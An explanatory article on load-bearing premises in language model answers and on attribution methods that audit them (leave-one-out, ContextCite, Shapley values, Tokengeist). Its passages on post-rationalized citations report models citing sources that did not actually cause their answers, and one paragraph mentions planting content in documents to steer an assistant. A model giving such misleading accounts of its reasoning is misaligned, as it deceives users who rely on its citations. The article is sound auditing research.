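# Load-bearing premises in language model reasoning and how to find them

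## What it means for a conclusion to rest on one premise

People use language models to read documents, weigh options and recommend what to do. A recommendation usually draws on several claims, which may come from the documents, the user, general knowledge or intermediate steps of reasoning. Many of these claims could be false without changing the recommendation, but occasionally the whole recommendation depends on one of them.

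Suppose a clinic asks an assistant which of two vaccine refrigerators to buy, and mentions that its power sometimes fails for up to eight hours. The assistant's software fetches nine passages from product sheets and reviews. The assistant recommends the cheaper refrigerator, listing its price, size, warranty and ability to stay cold for twelve hours without power. The twelve-hour figure comes from one sentence in one product sheet. If the true figure is two hours, the clinic should buy the other refrigerator, whereas a mistake about the warranty would hardly matter.

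A *premise* here is any claim an answer may rest on. A premise is *load-bearing* if removing or changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the model's conclusion. A *dependency audit* is any procedure that tests which premises a conclusion depends on. In the refrigerator case, a reader can see that the twelve-hour sentence ought to be load-bearing. But it may not have been load-bearing for the assistant, which might have made the same recommendation without it, for instance because its training text was full of praise for the brand.

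### How a language model produces an answer

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one of them, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a paper on tracing answers back to source text, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps:

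p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Here Q is the question, C is the material supplied with it, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the response R. A three-token response with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684.

A model's *context* is everything it receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents. Many assistants work by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In RAG, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes it, a search component retrieves relevant passages from a document store and adds them to the language model's context, and the model then writes an answer, often with citations. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), a function merges the question and the documents, most relevant first, into one sequence of tokens,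 which the model completes. Every passage enters the same calculation together with the question, and any of them can shift the probabilities of the answer, whereas a database lookup takes its answer from one identifiable record.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. Its tokens join the sequence too, so a step the model wrote earlier conditions the answer in the same way as a sentence from a product sheet. Claims can also come from outside the text. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that govern its calculations, and the weights store many facts. Researchers call this store *parametric memory*.

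Premises can therefore come from several places. In the clinic's case, the user's message gives the length of the power cuts, and a retrieved passage gives the twelve-hour figure. The comparison of twelve hours with eight may appear as a step in the chain of thought, while the fact that vaccines spoil in the warm probably comes from parametric memory. A researcher can delete a passage or a reasoning step with a text editor, but can't delete a fact in parametric memory that way. This causes problems when the same fact is in both the context and memory.

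### Support and dependence

A premise supports an answer if it entails the answer, alone or together with other premises. Anyone can check this by reading the claims. A particular model's answer causally depends on a premise if the answer changes when the premise does. Testing this requires changing the premise and running the model again.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) named the two relations for source attribution. A corroborative source supports a statement, and which sources do so doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. A contributive source helped cause the model to write the statement. The paper used "contributive" only for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the context. In their example of how much the two relations can differ, a model misreads a sentence in a document and writes something false. No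 source corroborates the false statement, but the misread sentence caused it.

More often, a premise supports a conclusion that does not depend on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but the model could have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then attached the document because it matched, and the output would look identical. Wallat and colleagues call a citation attached this way *post-rationalized*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations failed the causal condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization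 in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found a lower rate, roughly one citation in seven, on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. The rate evidently varies a good deal with the model and the test, but neither study found it negligible.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) looked for the same gap in puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle lists sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and a solver needs nothing else to answer the questions. In a puzzle on Pali, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), and two questions require that word. They call such an example load-bearing, and by their count 46 of 53 puzzles contain at least one. The label describes only the puzzle. To test models'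 behaviour, they deleted single examples and told three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) to abstain where information was missing. Across 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, Gemini did so twice, and Claude did so 21 times, about as often after a random deletion as after a damaging one.

On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Fourteen of the 21 cases are ties, which may only mean that Gemini had already failed the damaged question in the original, since the score covers all the questions in a puzzle. The criterion for unsolvability also treats words as indivisible, although a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from its parts. Even so, the seven improvements are hard to explain if Gemini was deriving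 its answers from the examples alone.

Models can also depend on a premise more than logic warrants. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority until a second message withdrew it. In half the cases B also had the highest score and remained the right choice, and in the other half the choice should have passed to someone else. All ten models answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay. A short chain of thought raised the lower figure to 74.5%. The models were also worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one on two sets of logic problems, but the pattern reversed on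 a set about tracking changing situations when they answered directly. All ten models are small by current standards, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the original statement of B's priority stayed in the context after the withdrawal. Part of the effect may come from models taking the second message as a hint that their answer was wrong.

Philosophers discuss this distinction as a question about *basing*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty but believes it because a coin came up heads. Turri argues that reasons are difference-makers, so if we learn that the eyewitness testimony made no difference to what the juror believes, we conclude that it was not her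 reason. A dependency audit applies much the same test to a program.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing, because models act correctly while giving faulty explanations and diagnose problems correctly without fixing them. This evidence concerns the link between a model's explanations and its actions. An answer could still depend on a passage in the context, and an experimenter can test whether a particular answer does.

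A premise can affect a conclusion without being a reason for it. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's that Turri discusses, a man believes he sees Sylvia, gets nervous, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that he is in pain. The first belief caused the second but is not a reason for it. Similarly, deleting a sentence from a context window shortens the text and moves the sentences around it, which might change the answer regardless of the deleted sentence's content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws the corresponding distinction for states inside a model. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but somebody who uses it to soak up spilled milk is not using that information. If removing a sentence changes the answer, then the answer depends on the sentence, but not necessarily on its content. To test whether the content matters, an experimenter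 has to replace the sentence with one stating a different fact and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Three readouts of a change

An experimenter who removes a premise needs a way to measure the effect on the answer. The simplest measure is the *answer flip*, which occurs when the model gives a different answer. The clinic cares about flips, but they are a coarse measure because a premise can lend an answer considerable support without being decisive. A single flip may also be due to chance, since the software draws tokens at random, so researchers usually repeat the run and report a flip rate.

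The *drop in log probability* is finer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the response the model originally gave and compare its probability with and without the removed text:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the premise, Q)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Halving the probability gives a drop of 0.69 nats. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a factor of two, in either direction, as the threshold for counting a source as relevant. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities. It also depends on the exact wording of the response, so the probability can drop even if the model would still give the same answer in other words. Measuring only a selected statement reduces this problem.

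*KL divergence* compares the entire distribution over possible answers. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the premise in place and p′(a) its probability without it, then

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

with the sum running over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses it to score the sentences in a chain of thought by how much each one shifts the final answers. No particular answer has to count as the correct or original one, which is convenient when a model spreads its bets. The cost, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, is that probability moving around among irrelevant answers can inflate the score.

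An example with invented numbers shows how far the readouts can diverge. A model is asked what year a bridge opened, and its original answer is 1933.

| Effect of removing the premise | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Top answer flips | Log-probability drop of "1933" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stands but weakens | 1933: 0.95; 1931: 0.05 | 1933: 0.55; 1931: 0.45 | No | 0.55 | 0.69 |
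| A near-tie tips over | 1933: 0.51; 1931: 0.49 | 1933: 0.49; 1931: 0.51 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Two wrong answers trade places | 1933: 0.60; 1931: 0.30; 1935: 0.10 | 1933: 0.60; 1931: 0.10; 1935: 0.30 | No | 0 | 0.22 |

When a model is nearly tied between two conclusions, changing a single premise can switch its answer. That premise meets the definition of load-bearing, but almost any other small edit to the context would have switched the answer too. Reporting only whether the answer changed doesn't distinguish such a premise from one the answer strongly depends on, so it helps to report a graded measure as well.

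### The bridge and the tunnel

All three readouts have the same weakness when several premises support the same answer. Suppose a model's context contains these sentences, and the question is again when the bridge opened.

- A: The bridge opened two years after the tunnel.
- B: The tunnel opened in 1931.
- C: The bridge opened in 1933.

We assume that the bridge is fictional, so the model's weights store no facts about it. We also assume that the model answers 1933 if and only if the sentences in its context entail 1933.

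C alone gives the answer. A and B also give it, since 1931 plus two is 1933, but only together, because A doesn't specify a year and B dates only the tunnel. A *minimal sufficient set* is a set of premises that yields the answer but would no longer do so if any premise were removed. The two minimal sufficient sets here are {A, B} and {C}. The set {A, C} also yields 1933 but is not minimal, because A can be removed.

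The *leave-one-out test* removes one premise at a time and keeps all the others. Without A or without B, the model still has C. Without C, it can use A and B to add two to 1931. The answer is 1933 every time, so every premise scores zero, but the answer still depends on the context, because the model could not answer with all three premises removed. The zero scores are due to *redundancy*, which means that several premises or sets of premises are each enough for the answer. If the experimenter removes C permanently and repeats the test, the model can no longer answer without A or without B, so both are load-bearing. A and B themselves have not changed, so whether a premise is load-bearing depends on what else is in the context.

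Philosophers illustrate the problem of redundant support with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would hold it up. Turri's principle that reasons make a difference is least secure in such cases, about which Turri concedes having no clear intuitions. In machine learning, the problem arises wherever people use leave-one-out scores. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that two inputs with an identical and critical role both score zero if one would have been enough. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) documents the same failure for retrieved passages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of model-driven agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out scores collapse there because removing an agent leaves its clone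 to do the same work. In written reasoning, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a model that reasons by several routes, each sufficient, will seem not to depend on its steps when an experimenter removes them one at a time.

One remedy is to remove premises in combination. The *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among players, does this systematically. The method adds premises to an empty context one at a time and credits the premise whose addition first produces the answer. It then averages each premise's credit over all possible orders. Suppose premise C produces the answer alone, while A and B produce it only together. Of the six possible orders, B gets the credit in A, B, C, and A gets it in B, A, C. C gets the credit in the other four, because it is added before A and B are both present. The values are therefore 2/3 for C and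 1/6 each for A and B, which add up to 1 and give C a larger share because it is sufficient alone.

Exact Shapley values take more computation than a leave-one-out test, which needs one extra run per premise. They need the result for every subset of premises, which means 8 runs for three premises. One context that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyse has 98 sentences, and therefore about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

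Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how far a premise is from being decisive. Its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the premise decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before a given vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/6. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) applied the measure to facts stored in a database, a setting close to that of a model with retrieved passages. As *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (2025) explains, the analyst first decides which facts are open to intervention and which to take as given. Every dependency audit requires the same choice. In the bridge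 example, the three sentences are open to intervention and the wording of the question is taken as given.

For the bridge, all three premises have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because each becomes decisive after one other premise is removed. C becomes decisive once A is removed, and A and B each become decisive once C is removed. Unlike the Shapley values, these equal scores don't reflect that C belongs to both of the smallest sets of premises whose removal destroys the answer, A and C or B and C. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a three-player game of the same structure, where every player has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 although one player belongs to both of the decisive coalitions.

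Shapley values are better for ranking sources by contribution, but the degree of responsibility is easier for someone checking the answer to act on. A value of 1/2 means that the answer would still be supported if any one premise were wrong, but not if certain pairs of premises were.

These scores don't show which route the language model took. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it; Billy's would have done so a moment later. A causal model that records only who threw treats the two throws alike. Once it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. A language model might likewise copy 1933 from C without adding anything to 1931, in which case A and B, like Billy's throw, contributed nothing to the result. It might instead do the sum and ignore C, or do both.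 Every combination of removals gives the same answers in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the model.

### A single load-bearing premise

A conclusion rests on one premise if that premise belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Such a premise is a *single load-bearing premise*, and no set of premises that omits it is enough for the conclusion. The bridge example has none, because {A, B} and {C} share no premise. In the clinic's case, the twelve-hour sentence is one if no combination of price, size and warranty yields the recommendation without it. If parametric memory alone is enough for the answer, the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one, and nothing in the context is load-bearing.

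This definition agrees with the leave-one-out test if adding premises never stops the reasoner from reaching the answer. If a premise belongs to every minimal sufficient set, the premises left after removing it contain no sufficient set, so the reasoner no longer reaches the answer. Conversely, if removing a premise stops the reasoner from reaching the answer, no set without that premise can be sufficient, so every minimal sufficient set must include it. Ideal deduction meets this condition, but language models often do not.

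*Learning What Matters* (2026) uses test questions that each require a chain of three blocks of context, with the answer in the last. A search for small sets of blocks that preserved the answer found sets of 1.4 to 1.6 blocks on average, and on 86 to 100% of the questions the set was smaller than the chain. When shown only the last block, the model often answered with the only value there. But when the model had the full context, removing a single block of the chain (a leave-one-out test) changed the answer 64 to 95% of the time. A block can therefore be load-bearing in the full context but missing from a minimal sufficient set, because the full context contains rival answers that the block rules out. When the two tests disagree like this, leave-one-out is the better guide to the answer the user received, because the model produced that answer from the full context.

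The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the smallest subset of steps that yields the same prediction as the whole chain of thought. It presents the result as a finding about behaviour and does not claim that deleted sentences reveal the model's internal computation.

### Load-bearing assumptions in human planning

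People identified load-bearing premises in one another's arguments well before they did so for machines. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) told planners to list a plan's assumptions and mark as important any whose negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls these assumptions "load-bearing". Bensinger, Arnold and gjm apply a similar idea to a person's own beliefs on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. They define a *crux* for a belief as another belief such that changing one's mind about it would greatly change one's mind about the first.

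Dewar distinguishes load-bearing assumptions from vulnerable ones, which events may well overturn. A plan for a romantic dinner depends entirely on the guest being free. That assumption is shaky for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday, but the plan depends on it equally in both cases. Dependency audits of language models show only that a conclusion depends on a premise, not whether the premise is false. Many load-bearing premises are true, and an answer that depends on one good source may be exactly what the user wanted.

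The same applies to *manipulation*, which here means planting content to steer the model's answer. If the manufacturer's marketing staff had added the twelve-hour figure to the product sheet to win over purchasing assistants, an audit would give the sentence the same score as if an engineer had measured the figure. The clinic can use a high score to decide which sentence to check, but it needs a test report to find out whether the figure is right and the document's history to find out who put it there.

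## Removing passages from the context

The clinic's assistant read nine passages before it recommended a refrigerator. The most direct way to find out which of them mattered is to remove passages and measure how much less probable the recommendation becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues named the task of identifying these passages *context attribution*. Everything in this section builds on removing passages, and most of the difficulty arises when the model can get the same fact from the context in more than one way.

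### Leave-one-out, step by step

An experimenter first splits the context into units, called *sources*, which can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words. Larger sources require fewer runs, but if a whole product sheet gets a high score, the clinic still doesn't know which line to check.

The experimenter then removes one source and gives the model the shortened context, the question and the original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer at this point. The software only reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the old one, which takes a single pass through the network. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the same drop in log probability as Cohen-Wang and colleagues for the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ:

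score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

A score of 3 nats means that the answer is about twenty times less probable without the source, and a negative score means that the answer is more probable without it. Scoring every source takes one pass for each, plus one for the full context. The clinic's nine passages therefore take ten passes, but treating each sentence as a source would take many more for the Wikipedia articles in the question-answering dataset TyDi QA, which average 166 sentences and run as long as 872.

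An answer often makes several claims, and the clinic may care about only one. The experimenter can then score that claim alone, using the probability of its tokens given the context and everything the model wrote before it.

Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The answer may then change because the deletion created a false statement, rather than because it removed a true one.

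### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once and works out their separate effects afterwards. It has four steps:

1. For each source, flip a fair coin to decide whether to keep it. The resulting list of ones and zeros is a *mask*.
2. Run the model on the sources kept and record the probability p of the original answer. Repeat with new masks.
3. Convert each probability to its *logit*, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas logits have no limits, so a straight line fits them better. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.99 has 4.6.
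4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask, and read its weights as the scores.

With d sources, the linear model is

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps source i and 0 if it doesn't. A weight of 3 means that the presence of the source multiplies the odds of the answer by about twenty. The fitting procedure, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

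This penalty reduces the number of runs the method needs. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite needed 32 runs, whereas leave-one-out needs 99. Ordinary regression would need roughly as many runs as there are sources, but if only k of the d sources matter, the number LASSO needs grows in proportion to k log d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that k is usually small. They estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs cover every statement in the answer. For the clinic's nine passages, plain leave-one-out takes less computation.

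The scores can also help check answers, because there is good reason to doubt a statement if the sources that led to it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers followed from the context, showing it either the full context or only the highest-scoring sources. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better with only the highest-scoring sources.

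Leave-one-out measures the effect of one small change to the context that produced the user's answer, while ContextCite averages over contexts that are missing about half the material and that the user's model was never given. This difference matters when sources overlap.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT is a collection of shortcuts for leave-one-out. The first gives the same results as the full calculation, apart from rounding. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the fiftieth sentence leaves the calculations for the first forty-nine unchanged, and the software can store and reuse them. On average, this saves about half the arithmetic. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 times.

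The second shortcut scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. For ten paragraphs of eight sentences each, full leave-one-out needs 81 passes. Scoring the paragraphs takes 11, and scoring the sentences of the top two takes another 17 on a context one-fifth as long. The shortcut works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

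Another way to speed up scoring is to have a smaller model of the same family assign probabilities to the answer that the large model wrote. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also screen the sources first, so that the large model rescores only those that remain. At the extreme, combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer then took a thirtieth of the time needed to write it.

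These correlations are high enough for ranking passages in bulk. The small model is riskier for auditing one important answer, because it may need a passage for a fact that the large model learned in training. Liu and colleagues judge every shortcut by how well it reproduces the large model's leave-one-out scores, so their results don't show whether those scores are the right ones to use.

### What copies do to the scores

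Leave-one-out gives a premise a score of zero when another route to the answer remains, as in the bridge example. ContextCite sometimes removes all the copies of a fact together, so their scores aren't zero, but it divides the credit among them. Suppose the answer's logit is high if at least one copy is present and low otherwise. With m copies, a given copy makes a difference only when the coin flips have removed the other m − 1, which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. With many runs and no LASSO penalty, the copy's weight is that fraction of the full effect. The table compares these scores with Shapley values, with the effect of removing every copy set to 1.

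| Situation | Leave-one-out, each sentence | ContextCite, each sentence | Shapley value, each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence states the fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two sentences state the same fact | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four sentences state the same fact | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two different sentences, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Four copies of a fact have a combined weight of only 1/2, so a fact looks less important the more often the context repeats it. The LASSO penalty makes this worse because it can push small weights to zero. ContextCite also gives the same weights to two copies of a sentence, when either is enough for the answer, as to two different sentences that are both needed. An error in one sentence does no harm in the first case but ruins the answer in the second. Running leave-one-out as well distinguishes the two cases and takes two extra passes.

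Copies of a fact are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDF files from a benchmark that marks where the evidence is. One file reports that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. This figure appears in both a chart and the text on page 7 and again on page 34, but the benchmark marks only the first chart. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the marked location. Across two samples combined, the rate was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. An AI model annotated the copies, and two human reviewers who checked a subset found that it had missed some, so the true rate is probably higher.

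Yuan and colleagues then took questions a model had answered correctly and masked the evidence, first only at the marked location and then at every copy they had found.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, all known copies masked | Still correct when the only location is masked (questions without copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
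| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

So for 41 to 56% of the correct answers, masking one location made the document seem unnecessary, but masking every location showed that the answer depended on it. The samples are small, but the gap is large for every model. Some answers stayed correct even with every location masked, perhaps because of lucky guesses, memory or copies that the annotators missed.

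Masking one copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that location, while masking every copy tests whether it depends on the fact. Neither test identifies which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues recommend masking all the copies together, which requires finding them first. Masking the copies found by their automatic search had 78% of the effect of masking the hand-annotated copies. A cruder rule, masking every occurrence of the key number or phrase, lowered survival at least as much but covered three times as much of the context. A model may fail after such a large deletion for reasons other than losing the fact.

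### Scoring only unique information

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, start from the opposite worry, that repetition might make a claim look more important than it is. Their method, RISE, gives each unit credit only for information that the rest of the context lacks. With T for the model's output, the contribution of unit Cᵢ is the *conditional mutual information*

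Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

and the score is that unit's share of the total:

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Conditional mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of outputs given the whole context and the distribution given everything except Cᵢ. The average is over many prompts, since a unit that never varies carries no information in this sense.

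Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with a traveller who asks the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say a good explanation should give A most of the credit and B almost none, because B added nothing new.

The formula doesn't do this, because A's advice also adds nothing given B's, and the calculation doesn't account for who spoke first. The paper's own Corollary 1 proves that two exact duplicates both score zero. If no other unit contributes, every score in the context is zero, and the audit misses the fact that was stated twice. Someone who trims a context by deleting every unit that scores zero would delete both copies and lose the fact.

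The corollary also contradicts the paper's Proposition 1, under which adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged. Suppose A's advice is the only informative unit and has a score of about 1. If B repeats it, A's score should stay at about 1 under the proposition but fall to 0 under the corollary. The corollary follows directly from the definition, so the proposition can't hold for exact copies.

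RISE therefore handles redundancy much like leave-one-out, which also measures what is lost when everything else stays in place. In a test with thirty GPT-2 prompts containing overlapping passages, the results were identical for both methods. Removing the top-ranked units lowered the answer's log probability by 3.79 more than removing the bottom-ranked ones, and the index of credit-splitting was 0.0139. In another test, with repeated and paraphrased text, RISE split credit among duplicates less than a removal method did (0.50 against 0.73), but the model's attention weights alone gave an even lower figure (0.29).

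A lemma in the appendix gives a better approach: score a group of units together against the rest of the context. A and B as a group then receive full credit for the left turn. The group's score can also be split by counting its units one at a time. Whichever of A and B is counted first gets all the credit, so crediting A alone requires an order from outside the formula, such as who spoke first. Scoring groups is the same remedy as masking copies as a set, and it also requires somebody to work out first which passages state the same fact.

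### Why the usual quality checks miss this

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite's scores with two standard measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how far the log probability of the original answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together. A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), adopted from earlier research on tracing outputs to training data, measures how well the scores predict the effects of random removals. The experimenter draws new masks, adds up the scores of the sources that each mask keeps, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the masks in the same order as the actual probabilities do.

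Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both checks, across three datasets and two models. This shows that its weights predict the effects of removal well. But both checks measure a source's importance by the effect of removing it, as do the methods under test.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that each check favours the method most similar to it. With k = 1, the top-k drop is essentially a leave-one-out score, and the LDS is close to the quantity that ContextCite fits. The choice of check can therefore decide which method scores higher. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, AttriBoT had by far the larger top-1 drop, 92.2 against 45.2 for ContextCite, while ContextCite had the higher LDS, 0.87 against 0.85.

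Neither check can detect a failure that all removal methods share. Suppose the model reads a fact in a passage but also knows it from training. Removing the passage has no effect because the model can still recall the fact, so every removal method gives the passage a score near zero. The top-k check doesn't detect this because removing the passage leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and the LDS doesn't because the predicted and actual effects are both zero.

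When the second route is another passage, random masks sometimes remove both, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold back a few runs and test the linear model on them. But this test can miss the model's errors. If the only relevant content in a context is two copies of one fact, the fitted weights wrongly predict that losing one copy will hurt, but they still put the masks in nearly the right order, and the LDS is about 0.82. That score would not look suspicious, because Trinh and colleagues measured values between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite on ordinary datasets.

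A more revealing check keeps the top-ranked sources and removes everything else. Trinh and colleagues do both and count correct answers instead of measuring probabilities:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top sources − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top sources) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

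Trinh and colleagues ran this test on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the full context's benefit on its own, but removing it reduced the benefit by only 7%. They interpret this as redundancy, since the other passages can supply the same information. The low necessity score alone would wrongly suggest that the passage was useless.

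### Premises that act through an earlier turn

A model can also create copies during a conversation by restating what it has read. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the document but might find no source for the second. ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place when it analyzes the second, and the age follows from that sentence even when the document is removed.

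This often happens in *agents*, models that work through a task over many turns and use tools such as search or booking systems. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer in turn 28, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The assistant had decided in turn 24 that the customer was eligible, based on a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record it had looked up in turn 9 using the user ID from turn 3. A *flat* audit, which scores all earlier turns once against the final claim, gave its highest score to turn 27, which only confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance.

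A flat audit misses turn 23 because it deletes the customer's message but leaves the assistant's decision in the transcript. The decision can still support the refund claim, even though the assistant might never have made that decision without the message. The audit measures each turn's direct effect but not its effect through later turns. Tang and colleagues call the result *provenance collapse*.

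Their program, Tokengeist, repeats the audit backwards through the conversation:

1. Score every earlier sentence against the claim, give each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the top three turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system's operator, stop there, since it is an original source.
3. If the assistant wrote the turn, treat the whole turn as the new target and audit it against everything before it.
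4. If the turn is the output of a tool, go to the assistant's turn that called the tool and continue from there.

The search goes back at most eight steps. Tokengeist then discards any link that scores less than 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn. Any attribution method can supply the scores.

Tang and colleagues tested this on recorded conversations with tool-using assistants, measuring *source recall*, the share of original sources that the search finds. With ContextCite on the model Qwen2.5-7B, recursion raised source recall from 41.6% to 85.7% on the ConFETTI conversations (a table in the paper gives 41.0% and 84.5%). On TauBench, whose conversations are longer, recall rose from 22.9% to 76.0%. The fixed link from a tool's output to the call explains part of the improvement in tracing individual steps, but little of the gain in source recall on TauBench, where the link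 alone added at most 4 points for methods based on attention weights.

Models often use distant text poorly, but distance from the claim explains only some of the sources that a flat audit based on attention weights misses. Tang and colleagues separated the effect of distance from that of indirect links. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the claim, the audit found 65% of those with a direct link but only 30% of those two or three links away. Among directly linked sources, it found 32% of those ten or more turns away. With recursion, the audit found around 90% in all these groups.

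This method takes considerable computation and time. Each ContextCite call in this test used 64 runs, and a recursive audit of one TauBench claim took 70 seconds on average, compared with 25.5 seconds for a flat audit. A typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, more than the number of runs, which may be one reason flat ContextCite found so few sources.

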